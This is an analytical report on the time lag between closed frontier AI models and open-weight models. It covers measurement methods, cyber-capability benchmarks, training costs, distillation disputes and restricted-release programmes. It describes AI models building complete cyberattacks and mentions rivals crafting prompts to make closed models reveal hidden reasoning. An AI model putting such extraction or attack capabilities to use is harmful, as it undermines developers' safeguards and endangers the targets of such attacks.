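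130 days is therefore a fair estimate of how long open models took to match o1-preview. The 46-day figure for the full o1 is based mainly on one mathematics competition, and R1 did not match the full o1 on everything.

### Epoch AI's day-by-day method

To measure the lag in 2026, Epoch AI took each day from 1 January to 28 May and found the open model with the highest score so far on its general index. It then looked back for the last day on which the best model in the world was not significantly better than that open model:

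lag on a given day = that day − last day on which the frontier was not significantly better

The average over all the days was four months.

The result depends heavily on how Epoch AI defines "significantly". Epoch AI draws benchmark results at random from its data, recalculates all the scores, and repeats this many times. An open model needs to beat the older model in only 5% of the recalculations to count as having caught up. When Epoch AI instead required the open model's main score to be higher than the older model's, the average lag rose from four months to six.

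Kimi K2.6, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, is an example of this. It scored 151.60, above GPT-5 (150.00, released in August 2025) but below Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.45, released on 18 November 2025). Under the stricter rule, it was therefore at least 153 days behind, counting from Gemini 3 Pro's release.

But its uncertainty range runs from 148.44 to 159.28, so it might outscore Gemini 3 Pro in 5% of the recalculations, and do the same against the models OpenAI released in December. If Claude Opus 4.6, released on 5 February 2026, was the first model to clearly outscore it, the lag at release falls to 74 days.

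Epoch AI's earlier study covered January 2023 to October 2025 and found an average lag of 3.5 months, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.3 months. For each level of the index, Epoch AI measured the time between the first closed model to reach it and the first open one. It then averaged over levels instead of days.

This study also counted near ties as matches, so it treated DeepSeek-V2 as GPT-4's equal after about 14 months, although DeepSeek-V2 scored 125 and GPT-4 scored 126. The shortest lag it found was zero, for part of 2024, because Llama 3.1 405B was statistically level with the best closed model until o1-mini came out in September.

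The two studies use similar but not identical methods, and four months is well within the earlier study's interval. The increase from about three months to four is therefore weak evidence that open models were falling further behind.

### Raschka's count from each release

Raschka's look-back rule, which gave Llama 3.1 405B a lag of 71 days, resembles Epoch AI's stricter test, because an open model has to reach the closed model's actual score. But Raschka applies it on the day an open model's weights come out:

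| Open model | Weights released | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | 4 November 2026 | 64 |
| Ergo (Amazon) | 1 December 2026 | 175 |

Ergo was the best American open model, so its 175-day lag shows how far American open developers trailed the best closed models. It does not mean that open models as a whole had suddenly fallen further behind, because Kimi K3.1 Pro, a better open model, was already available.

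Raschka found the best Chinese open model about three months behind the closed models and the best American one about six months behind. On 3 December, the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368 on the Progress Index. The Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The American model, Ergo, scored 323, which Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier.

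As with Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, the lag increases by one day every day until a better open model comes out. If the best open model is L days behind at release and nothing better appears for T days, then

average lag over the period = L + T/2

If Moonshot's model kept its lead among open models for 100 days, for example, its lag would rise from 64 days to 164 and average 114. One writer could then report that open models were two months behind and another that they were nearly four, even if both agreed about the models themselves. This is one reason Epoch AI's stricter average of six months is longer than most of Raschka's figures.

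Some of the lag at release also comes from the open developer's schedule. Moonshot began selling API access to Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October and released the weights 12 days later, on the last day it had promised. Two indexes from the same firm can also imply different lags for the same model. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported that the model scored 55 on a different Artificial Analysis index, the Intelligence Index, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 53 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58.

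### Private tests give longer lags

*How far behind are open models?* reports that open models lag closed ones by 8 to 10 months on private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months on public ones. It sets score thresholds on each benchmark, usually five percentage points apart, and measures the time from when a closed model first reaches each threshold to when an open model does.

This rule can produce longer lags than a comparison of whole models, because a strong open model may pass several marks at once, including some that closed models reached long before. In the comments, a reader worked out which lags would be added if DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model from April 2026, scored high on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-2. Marks that closed models first reached in November 2025 would add lags of five months, and marks they reached earlier would add lags of eight or nine. One of the post's writers agreed. The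 longer lags measure how long open models took to reach the older marks, even though the new model is closer to the frontier than that.

But the method treats public and private benchmarks alike, so it does not explain why private ones show almost twice the lag. Training on public questions, or similar ones, remains a likely reason. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found a similar pattern with DeepSeek V4 Pro. The model matched closed models from about two months earlier on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, but on a set CAISI had fixed before seeing any results, it matched GPT-5, from about eight months earlier.

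These are some of CAISI's results, in per cent:

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (OTIS-AIME) | 97 | 92 | 100 |
| Graduate science (GPQA Diamond) | 90 | 91 | 96 |
| Fixing real software bugs (SWE-Bench Verified) | 74 | 79 | 81 |
| Visual puzzles (ARC-AGI-2, partly private) | 46 | 63 | 79 |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench, private) | 44 | 60 | 78 |
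| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 32 | 46 | 71 |

The open model nearly keeps up on the first three tests and falls well behind on the others. Tuning to public questions cannot fully explain this, because the hacking challenges are public too. The mathematics and science tests are also too easy to separate these models clearly. If three models all score above 90%, the gaps between their scores can only be small, even if one model is much better.

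CAISI combines its tests with a statistical model from educational testing. Each AI model i has an ability θᵢ and each task j has a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

The centre then fits the model abilities and task difficulties that best explain all the results. On its reporting scale, a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, Claude Opus 4.6 should succeed about 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

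CAISI is part of the US government and was testing a Chinese competitor, so some readers may suspect bias. It chose the benchmarks in advance, which makes this less of a concern. It also ran the weights on computers it rented and reproduced DeepSeek's published science score, which makes a faulty installation unlikely.

Other private tests are more questionable. To protect secret questions, evaluators often run open models through outside hosting companies, whose software sometimes makes the models slightly worse. OpenAI has had access to material from FrontierMath, a private mathematics test, and the ARC tests have passed through closed companies' APIs. This exposure could help closed models and make the lag look longer.

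*How far behind are open models?* also has a problem with its choice of data. Few benchmarks cover every important model, so the post used Claude Opus 4.7 to judge which comparisons were fair. The post overrode those judgments several times, always to include more data. Its estimate of 8 to 10 months is therefore rougher than the number of benchmarks suggests.

### The lag in hacking

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, put open models four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking in mid-2026. The four-month figure comes from 70 separate tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a code. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier.

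The higher figure comes from a simulated 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 computers. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 until step 11, then stalled. Overall it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months old.

DeepSeek V4 Pro's results differed even more between the two kinds of test. It was five months behind on the separate tasks, but on the network it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not led in hacking. This suggests that open models have more trouble with long attacks than with single skills. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence, though, because it has fewer of these simulations. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan.

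CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) agrees with the lower British figure. It rates GLM-5.2 on par with Claude Opus 4.6 at hacking and with GPT-5.2, from December 2025, overall.

The two institutes then tested Moonshot's next model together. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports these results:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Best closed models |
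|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached in the network attack (of 32) | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Flaws turned into full control of the target program (of 41) | – | 0 | 20 |

The second row comes from ExploitBench, which tests how well models can exploit known flaws in the software that runs web-page code in Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 made partial progress on many of the flaws but never reached the most dangerous result, in which an attacker can run any code they like. It scored 32% overall, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2.

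The institutes do not convert these results into months. Raschka's figure of 95 days for Kimi K3 covers general ability, so it cannot be used as the lag in hacking. Kimi K3 was clearly better at hacking than GLM-5.2 but still far behind the best closed models.

Z.ai's GLM-5.3 followed in August. Z.ai reported that it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). That beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so there was no lag on this test. On ExploitBench, however, GLM-5.3 trailed both models. Barry's *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* bases that figure on Epoch AI's hacking index, which combines several tests.

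Anthropic's comparison falls between these results. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) compared GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced five months earlier and offered only to selected organisations. They concluded that both models could build complete attacks without human help. The models may still differ in overall quality, and Anthropic competes with Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3. Still, five months is a useful figure for how long this kind of ability took to go from restricted access to free download.

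### Seven measurements of GLM-5.2

It is easier to see why the estimates disagree when the open model stays the same. Several evaluators tested GLM-5.2, which came out on 16 June 2026:

| Evaluator and test | Closed model at a similar level | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai, coding | Between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | 2 at most |
| yaroslavvb, Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 |
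| AISI, separate hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| CAISI, hacking | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| SemiAnalysis, work as an agent | GPT-5.2 | 6 |
| CAISI, overall ability | GPT-5.2 | 6 |
| AISI, simulated network attack | Claude Opus 4.5 | Nearly 7 |

These differences come mostly from the tasks tested, and neither the release date nor the growth of the lag over time can explain them. The developer's own estimate of the lag is the shortest, and CAISI's test results are a reason to treat it with caution. On the public software test SWE-Bench Verified, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On PortBench, whose tasks Z.ai could not have seen, the scores were 42% and 78%. CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly worse on PortBench than Claude Opus 4.6, which is older than the two models Z.ai had chosen for comparison.

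The lag can also be longer on unusual tasks. Epoch AI tested whether models could reason from photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, a task developers are unlikely to have trained for directly. Open models were about seven months behind, according to its list of findings.

An index of common tasks may be the most relevant measure for someone choosing a model for everyday programming. If the concern is what an open model could do on an unfamiliar or long task, the lag estimates of six months and more are probably more accurate.

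### Closed models before their release

These lags don't include the time a developer has a closed model before announcing it. SemiAnalysis estimates that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. It also estimates that if Claude Mythos finished training in mid-February 2026, Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, 114 days later.

On that assumption, Ergo's lag grows from 175 days to 289, or more than nine months, when counted from the end of training. The longer figure measures how long Anthropic had such a model before the public could download an equal one. It is less useful for comparing how fast Amazon and Anthropic work, because Amazon also needed time between training Ergo and releasing it.

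Closed developers may also never release their best model. Epoch AI gives this as one of two reasons its four-month estimate of the lag may be too low. The other is open models' weaker results on private tests.

### Is the lag getting shorter?

The evaluators who have measured more than once do not agree:

| Measure | Earlier lag in months | Later lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general ability | 3.5 (January 2023 to October 2025) | 4 (January to May 2026) |
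| yaroslavvb, general ability | 9.8 (December 2024) | 3.4 (June 2026) |
| SemiAnalysis, first model of a new kind | 8.5 (o1) | 4.8 (Claude Opus 4.5) |
| CAISI, general ability | 8 (April 2026) | 6 (June 2026) |
| AISI, hacking | 6–10 (January to September 2025) | 4–7 (April to June 2026) |

Contrary to most of these, *How far behind are open models?* found that the lag was shortest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and had grown since.

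Part of this conflict comes from the choice of starting point. yaroslavvb measured a lag of 9.8 months for DeepSeek V3, which came out less than four weeks before R1. The trend falls if the line starts at V3 but can rise if it starts at R1. The index also matters. *How far do open weights trail the frontier* repeated yaroslavvb's analysis with Epoch AI's index and got a noticeably different curve.

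SemiAnalysis makes the boldest claim, that open developers need half as long to catch up with each new kind of model as with the one before. It divides the history into early chatbots, reasoning models and agents, which carry out long tasks with tools. That gives only three data points, and the last depends on which model is chosen as the first agent. SemiAnalysis chose Claude Opus 4.5, which an open model passed after 4.8 months. GPT-5.2 came out at about the same time and scored higher on the same tests, and open models took six months to pass it.

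The speed of the frontier complicates all of these comparisons. A lag in months is roughly the gap in ability divided by the rate at which the best models improve:

lag ≈ gap in points / points gained per year

Epoch AI's average gap in early 2026 was 8 points, about the same as the 7 points in its earlier study. At the current rate of 14 points a year, the frontier takes about seven months to rise 8 points. At the old rate of 6 points a year, it would take 16 months. The lag in months can therefore shrink because the frontier moves faster, even if open models remain as far behind in what they can do.

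Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found a smaller gap of 5 points on 1 September 2026. Mozilla, which campaigns for open software, also estimated the lag from the length of the tasks that models can complete, using data from the research group METR. It found that closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open models could. Since the closed models' task length doubled every 5.5 months, the lag was

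5.5 × log₂(1.74) ≈ 4.4 months

Mozilla estimated that the open models' task length doubled faster, every 3.9 months. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months, but this forecast is unreliable because the open models' trend line is fitted to so few models. A commenter on *How far behind are open models?* noted that the last Chinese model METR had tested by then was Kimi K2, from November 2025. It did about as well as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was more than eight months older.

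The data show no reliable trend in the lag for general ability. Raschka's figures for the leading open models went from 71 days to 130, then 95, then 64. The evidence for a shorter lag is better in hacking, where AISI compared similar tests in both years. But Epoch AI later found a lag of six to seven months, which gives no sign that the lag kept shrinking, though it used a different index.

In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, Dborin extrapolated from a plot of the gap on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index and predicted that open models would reach the frontier on that date. On the day, Raschka found that the best open model was 93 days behind.

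## What makes the gap short or long?

A free model close to GPT-3 took 25 months to appear, while the best open language models have recently trailed closed ones by a few months. The cost of training explains much of the GPT-3 delay but little of the variation between fields. Skill, published knowledge and distillation affect how soon a second developer can match a model. The public gets an open equivalent only when a developer who can match the model is also willing to publish the weights.

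### The cost of training

Ben Cottier's study for Rethink Priorities estimates what OpenAI spent on GPT-3 and what Meta spent on copying it. Cottier is 90% confident in each of the ranges:

| | GPT-3 (2020) | OPT-175B (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Final training run | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
| All computing, including experiments and failed attempts | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
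| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

The final run became about seven times cheaper in two years, mainly because of better chips. The cost of a run is roughly

cost = price of chip time × operations / (top speed of the chip × share of that speed achieved)

OpenAI's chips had a top speed of 125 trillion operations per second and reportedly achieved 21% of it, or about 26 trillion. Meta's newer chips had a top speed of 312 trillion and achieved 47% of it, or about 147 trillion. OpenAI therefore needed 5.6 times as much chip time as Meta for the same amount of training, and the two kinds of chip cost about the same to rent. Better software probably helped keep Meta's chips busier.

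The sevenfold fall in cost makes Meta look somewhat more efficient than it was. In January 2023 Cottier accepted that OPT, which cost Meta $1.7 million, was very likely significantly worse than GPT-3 overall.

In March 2022, DeepMind found that smaller models trained on more text often do better, which suggested that matching GPT-3 could take even less compute. Cottier estimates that a model with 15 billion weights, trained on about 1 trillion tokens, would match GPT-3. That takes 6 × 15 billion × 1 trillion = 9 × 10²² operations, under a third of GPT-3's total. A year later, LLaMA-13B showed that the estimate was about right. But DeepMind's finding came too late for OPT, which Meta had already trained.

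Low cost also helps explain why Stable Diffusion appeared so quickly. Training it took about a sixth as many operations as training GPT-3, and it used the newer chips. By Cottier's rough calculation, it cost about $330,000, or 1/36 as much as GPT-3's final training run.

Across all the cases, however, cheap training did not reliably mean a short lag:

| Closed system | Open model | Lag in months | Cost of training the open model |
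|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | DeepSeek-R1 | 4 | $5.6 million for its base model (disputed) |
| DALL-E 2 | Stable Diffusion | Under 5 | $300,000–600,000 |
| GPT-2 | OpenGPT-2 | 6 | $50,000 |
| Google's voice cloning | Jemine's reproduction | 12 | A few graphics processors |
| WaveNet | Yamamoto's vocoder | 17 | One gaming graphics card |
| GPT-3 | BLOOM | 25 | About $3 million |

The most expensive open model in the table has the shortest lag, while open versions of the speech systems took a year or more, even though a student or a single programmer could afford to train them. Cost mostly determines who can try to build an open version. In 2022, $3 million was too much for a university group without outside help, but a company like DeepSeek could have paid it.

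### Skill

Developers can replace some skill with money, because a bigger budget pays for more failed attempts. Cottier estimates that copying GPT-3 by May 2022 with $2 million of computing would have taken the talent and hardware of the top three to seven AI laboratories. With $10 million, about four people would have been enough, if they had two years of combined experience in training models with over a billion weights. These figures are rough, and the budget ranges overlap, with the smaller going up to $5 million and the larger starting at $3 million.

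Salary costs understate how important skill was. Rethink Priorities estimates that computing for a typical model of this kind cost 16 times as much as the team's pay (range: 3 to 81 times). But that comparison doesn't account for how hard it is to find engineers who can keep hundreds of chips working together for weeks. Such engineers made up about 40% of the teams.

Connor Leahy's weak copy of GPT-2 is the clearest evidence that skill matters separately from money. He had enough chips but made mistakes in details of the set-up that two other students got right a couple of months later.

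We can't separate the effects of money and engineering experience in the GPT-3 cases. Cottier is 85% confident that every publicly known model like GPT-3 came from an AI company with more than $10 million in capital, or from such a company working with universities or a state. These groups had both money and experienced engineers. EleutherAI never had enough chips to test whether its team could train a model as large as GPT-3.

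### Published knowledge and publicity

Cottier uses the term "diffusion cascade" for the way published by-products help outsiders rebuild a closed model. One group releases a tool or dataset that makes the next group's work easier, and that group then publishes something useful too.

Free training software, such as NVIDIA's Megatron-LM, can shorten the gap. At two bytes per weight, a model the size of GPT-3 takes up 350 gigabytes, while each of Meta's chips had 80 gigabytes of memory. Developers therefore have to divide the model among many chips, which sit idle much of the time if the work is divided badly. OpenAI did not publish the software it used for this. NVIDIA and its collaborators explained a method in April 2021, and the developers of Jurassic-1-Jumbo, GPT-NeoX-20B, OPT-175B and BLOOM all used Megatron-LM. Aaron Gokaslan, who co-created OpenGPT-2, said that with this code and enough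 money, a high school student could copy GPT-2.

Cottier considers open tools the most important part of the cascade, followed by the details that accumulate in research papers. But publicity about GPT-3 may have mattered even more. Rethink Priorities ranks it first among the things that sped up similar models, ahead of donated computing time and open tools. DeepMind and Google already had the chips, data and engineers, but they were slower to recognise how useful such a large model would be, and learned this from GPT-3.

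Cottier's best guess is that GPT-3 brought forward DeepMind's and Google's work on larger models by six months, with a wide range of 1 to 18 months because so little is known. The estimate relies on comments from three researchers and on earlier trends in computing, which suggest that GPT-3 arrived about 11 months early.

AlphaFold 2 and AlphaFold 3 allow a rough test of how much published detail matters. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes how academics built a rival to AlphaFold 2 within seven months, when they knew only the main features of its design. Their program scored about 80% on a measure of accuracy, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2. DeepMind published AlphaFold 3's method when it announced the model, and Chai-1 matched it on an important task in four months. This is consistent with the idea that published detail shortens the gap, but Chai-1 came from a start-up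 with a commercial reason to hurry.

Outsiders may sometimes need little more than the news that something works to reproduce it. Epoch AI reports a rumour that Anthropic reproduced OpenAI's o1 within about two weeks of its announcement. SemiAnalysis sees a repeating cycle in which one laboratory makes an advance and others then work out how. Secrecy can lengthen each cycle, but customers can still study what the new model does.

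Data was a minor obstacle for language models but a serious one for speech models. Collecting GPT-3's raw training text cost an estimated $660,000, a small fraction of the computing bill. But Google's voice-cloning system depended on private recordings that Jemine could not get, which helps to explain why open models may have needed up to three and a half years to match its quality.

### How distillation works

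Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) distinguishes two forms of distillation, which differ in how much the developer can see of the stronger model, the teacher. If the developer can see the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token k, the student learns to match all of them:

error = −Σ p_teacher(k) × ln p_student(k)

If the developer can see only the teacher's text, the student learns to predict the token the teacher chose:

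error = −ln p_student(chosen token)

A rival who uses a closed model through an API is normally limited to the second form. The rival collects prompts, sends them to the closed model, filters the answers and trains its own model on what is left. The closed model's reasoning is especially useful because it shows the new model how to reach an answer. Closed developers usually hide this reasoning, so rivals look for prompts that make the model write it out.

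DeepSeek demonstrated the technique by training smaller models on 800,000 answers from its own R1, or about 4 billion tokens. A model with 32 billion weights solved 72.6% of the AIME mathematics problems, close to R1's 79.8%. One with 1.5 billion weights solved only 28.9%, so a developer still needs a fairly large model to reproduce most of the original model's abilities.

### The dispute of September 2026

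On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling American models on an industrial scale. CyberScoop reported that the agencies' advisory called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategy. According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, partly through resellers and large pools of fraudulent accounts. MiniMax allegedly switched to distilling a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

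The agencies also disputed the best-known evidence that followers can build models cheaply. They called the $5.6 million figure for training DeepSeek V3, the base model for R1, misleading because it leaves out the cost of the data DeepSeek took from American models.

China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations groundless. It argued that distillation is a neutral technique that developers use everywhere, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times. The ministry had said in July that many American companies distil Chinese models too. Chen and Li also object that the advisory gave no evidence.

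Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals As Chip Curbs* (2026) independently supports the claim that distillation is widespread. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, and found increasingly sophisticated ways of using American models' output. It also notes that distillation is not illegal, though using a model's output to build a competitor breaks the American companies' terms of service.

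The widespread use of distillation does not show that it caused the short lags, and some of the agencies' examples fit the dates badly. Their list of models that DeepSeek distilled includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released seven months after R1. They also said Moonshot used Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, but Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and Moonshot published K3's weights in July. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models at the American research institute Ai2, had already argued in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that this timing made any effect on K3 unlikely.

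### How much of the catch-up comes from distillation?

In February 2026, Anthropic reported over 150,000 exchanges with Claude by DeepSeek, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 13 million by MiniMax. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Lambert estimates that Moonshot and MiniMax together obtained 150 to 400 billion tokens. That is far more than the 20 billion tokens in a similar dataset for Ai2's Olmo 3, and it could have noticeably improved the two companies' models.

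Lambert expected DeepSeek's use of Claude to have a negligible effect. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges with Claude are less than a fifth of the number of examples it had used to distil R1. DeepSeek may have taken more from other companies' models, since OpenAI has also accused it of distillation.

Distilled examples can't replace the later stage of training, in which a reasoning model has to learn from its own attempts rather than another model's answers. The model tries a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a researcher at the start-up Zyphra, describes distilled data as a cheap way to begin this process. DeepSeek trained an early version of R1 without distilled examples. That version was less efficient and its answers were a little odd, but it learned to reason.

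In *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, Lambert (2026) attributed "a large portion" of the catching up to distillation, but later that month doubted that it was crucial to the Chinese companies' later training. By August, Lambert thought its effect was shrinking. Lambert and the Zyphra researcher both use distillation in their work, which gives them a reason to defend it, and Anthropic has a commercial reason to emphasise the harm.

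Cutting off distillation would be the best test of how much it shortens the gap. The White House adviser Michael Kratsios argued that distilled models' abilities may not hold up as American companies get better at blocking the practice, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts a temporary setback that would be worst for independent companies without a large technology firm's data.

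The existing cases don't settle whether an open model can catch up quickly without a teacher model of similar quality. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 could build complete cyberattacks only five months after the restricted Claude Mythos Preview. But Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos, had by then been on public sale for about two months, so Z.ai could have used it as a teacher.

### Can a follower with a tenth of the computing power keep up?

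In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Epoch AI considers three ways such followers might compensate, and whether each helps them more than it helps the leaders.

The first is to invent better methods. This probably favours the leaders, because researchers need chips to test ideas, and AI companies use most of their computing power for experiments. OpenAI and Anthropic also pay early-career researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, even after adjusting for living costs.

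Followers can also copy the leaders' methods, but leaders can copy theirs, especially if the followers publish them. Copying also takes time. Even a company that fully understood a new model on the day of its release might need three months to train its own.

Distillation is the only approach that clearly helps followers more than leaders. Epoch AI guesses that it can cut the computing followers need several times over, though probably not tenfold. The evidence includes Ai2's Olmo 3, which beat the best open models of its size with one-sixth as many training tokens. Distillation explains at most that sixfold reduction, because Ai2 also made other improvements.

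A simple formula shows how such savings affect the lag. If the leaders have R times as much effective computing power as a follower, and everyone's grows by a factor of g each year, then

lag in years = ln R / ln g

Suppose, for illustration, that g is 10. A follower with a tenth of the leaders' computing power is then a year behind. If distillation and copying shrink the difference to a factor of 2.5, the lag falls to just under five months. If both sides expand at the same rate, the lag stays the same, however much they spend. Lambert is surprised that the lag has not grown much, given the American companies' resources. Similar growth rates may explain this, since Epoch AI guesses that the ratio between the two sides' computing power has hardly changed.

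DeepSeek-R1 is the best evidence that the gap depends on more than computing power. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took about a tenth as many operations as training o1, though the figure for o1 is speculative. R1 appeared just as a new method was spreading, when a good idea could make up for an unusually large difference in computing power.

### Who is willing to publish?

When other companies match a closed model, the public benefits only if one of them releases the weights. The lag therefore has two parts:

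lag = time until another developer can match the model + time until a developer who can match it publishes

Naver had a model on GPT-3's scale after 12 months, but it took about as long again for the public to get one. None of the nine such models that preceded OPT-175B had widely available weights, and the public had to wait until month 25 for BLOOM. The cost of building a model and the willingness to release it are hard to separate here, because a company that has spent millions on a model has a strong reason to sell access to it.

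Meta opened its Llama models partly because outside developers would improve them. In his 2024 essay *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, Mark Zuckerberg also argued that open models protect users' privacy and are safer because more people can examine them. Meta later moved towards keeping its next generation of models closed, then said it would "eventually" offer open versions.

For Chinese companies, strong open models attract users and investors. The success of DeepSeek's R1 also changed its rivals' plans. Baidu had been committed to closed models but opened ERNIE 4.5, citing DeepSeek as a reason. Since mid-2024, Alibaba has published most of its models but kept the best ones closed, including its latest image and video generators.

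Amazon's motive for opening Ergo is less clear. The company earns much of its profit by renting out computers, so it could gain if customers ran a free model on them, but that is only an inference from its business.

Developers' willingness to release their models explains some differences in the lag that cost and skill cannot. Microsoft could have released VALL-E at any time but chose not to, while MiniMax nearly closed the gap in video by publishing one model. Stable Diffusion is a less informative case because training was cheap, the method and training images were public, and Stability AI wanted to publish. All of these favoured a short lag, and no comparison shows which mattered most.

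The supply of open models could also shrink for financial reasons. Lambert predicted in *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026) that Chinese developers of open models might have trouble raising money as early as late 2026, and that the effects would appear in their models three to nine months later.

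## Has the delay given anyone useful time?

In April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything similar. Open-weight models of roughly that ability followed about five to seven months later. Some defenders used the time well. Mozilla fixed as many security bugs in its Firefox browser in one month as in the previous 14 months. But six weeks into the project, maintainers of open-source software had repaired only 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them.

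### The case for a preparation period

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes the lag in hacking ability as "preparation time" for defenders before similar abilities become available without a developer's safeguards. An open equivalent may also be cheaper. AISI estimates that one long simulated attack cost $46 with the open model GLM-5.2 and about $85 with comparable closed models.

The warning can help even people who never use the closed model. A bank that learns of a convincing voice-cloning system, for example, can stop identifying customers by voice. For a software flaw, the time to spare is roughly

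time to spare = lag − time to find the flaw − time to repair it − time for users to install the repair

Suppose the lag is 150 days and someone finds a flaw on day 30. If the repair takes 75 days and users need another 45 to install it, they finish on day 150, just as the lag ends.

### Objections and replies

The delay may be too short to be useful. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations will need the best security tools, and it would be hard to reach them all in the four to seven months that AISI measured. Sometimes there is hardly any delay. When Microsoft withheld its voice-cloning model VALL-E, people could already download a weaker one. The best counterargument is that defenders can protect many people by starting with the few companies and projects that write the software billions of people use.

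People may also waste the time. Nine months after announcing GPT-2, OpenAI still could not reliably detect the model's output. But most people got only a warning about GPT-2, whereas Anthropic gave defenders its model, which could do part of the defensive work.

Closed access also keeps out independent researchers. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Schneier (2026) complained that Anthropic withheld details and expected people to trust it. The journalists Baptista and Chen reported that Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, argued that small security teams and open-source developers should have such tools too. A developer can answer Schneier's complaint by admitting outside testers, as Anthropic did with AISI, but this doesn't answer Z.ai's because the developer still decides who gets access. Even after Anthropic expanded the project in June, only about 200 organisations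 had access.

Finally, announcing a dangerous ability may encourage rivals to copy it, as publicity about GPT-3 probably did. According to Axios, Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find security flaws and presented it as a challenge to Mythos. But OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made a similar jump in AISI's hacking tests in the same month as Mythos Preview, too soon for OpenAI to have copied it. At least one rival would therefore have developed the ability without the announcement, and defenders would have had no warning.

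### What Mythos Preview could do

Anthropic (2026) announced the restricted programme, Project Glasswing, on 7 April. Its partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

Schneier disputed that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. The security company Aisle reported in June that its own system beat Mythos in several tests, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). Anthropic itself accepted that models already on sale could find many flaws.

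The evidence for a jump is stronger in building working attacks from flaws, which is a separate skill from finding them. Epoch AI combined about 15 hacking benchmarks, most of which measure attack-building, and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend. The restriction therefore probably did more to delay attacks than to give defenders a unique way to find bugs.

### How much did defenders repair?

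By 22 May, the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their software, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). One partner, the internet company Cloudflare, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high- or critical-severity.

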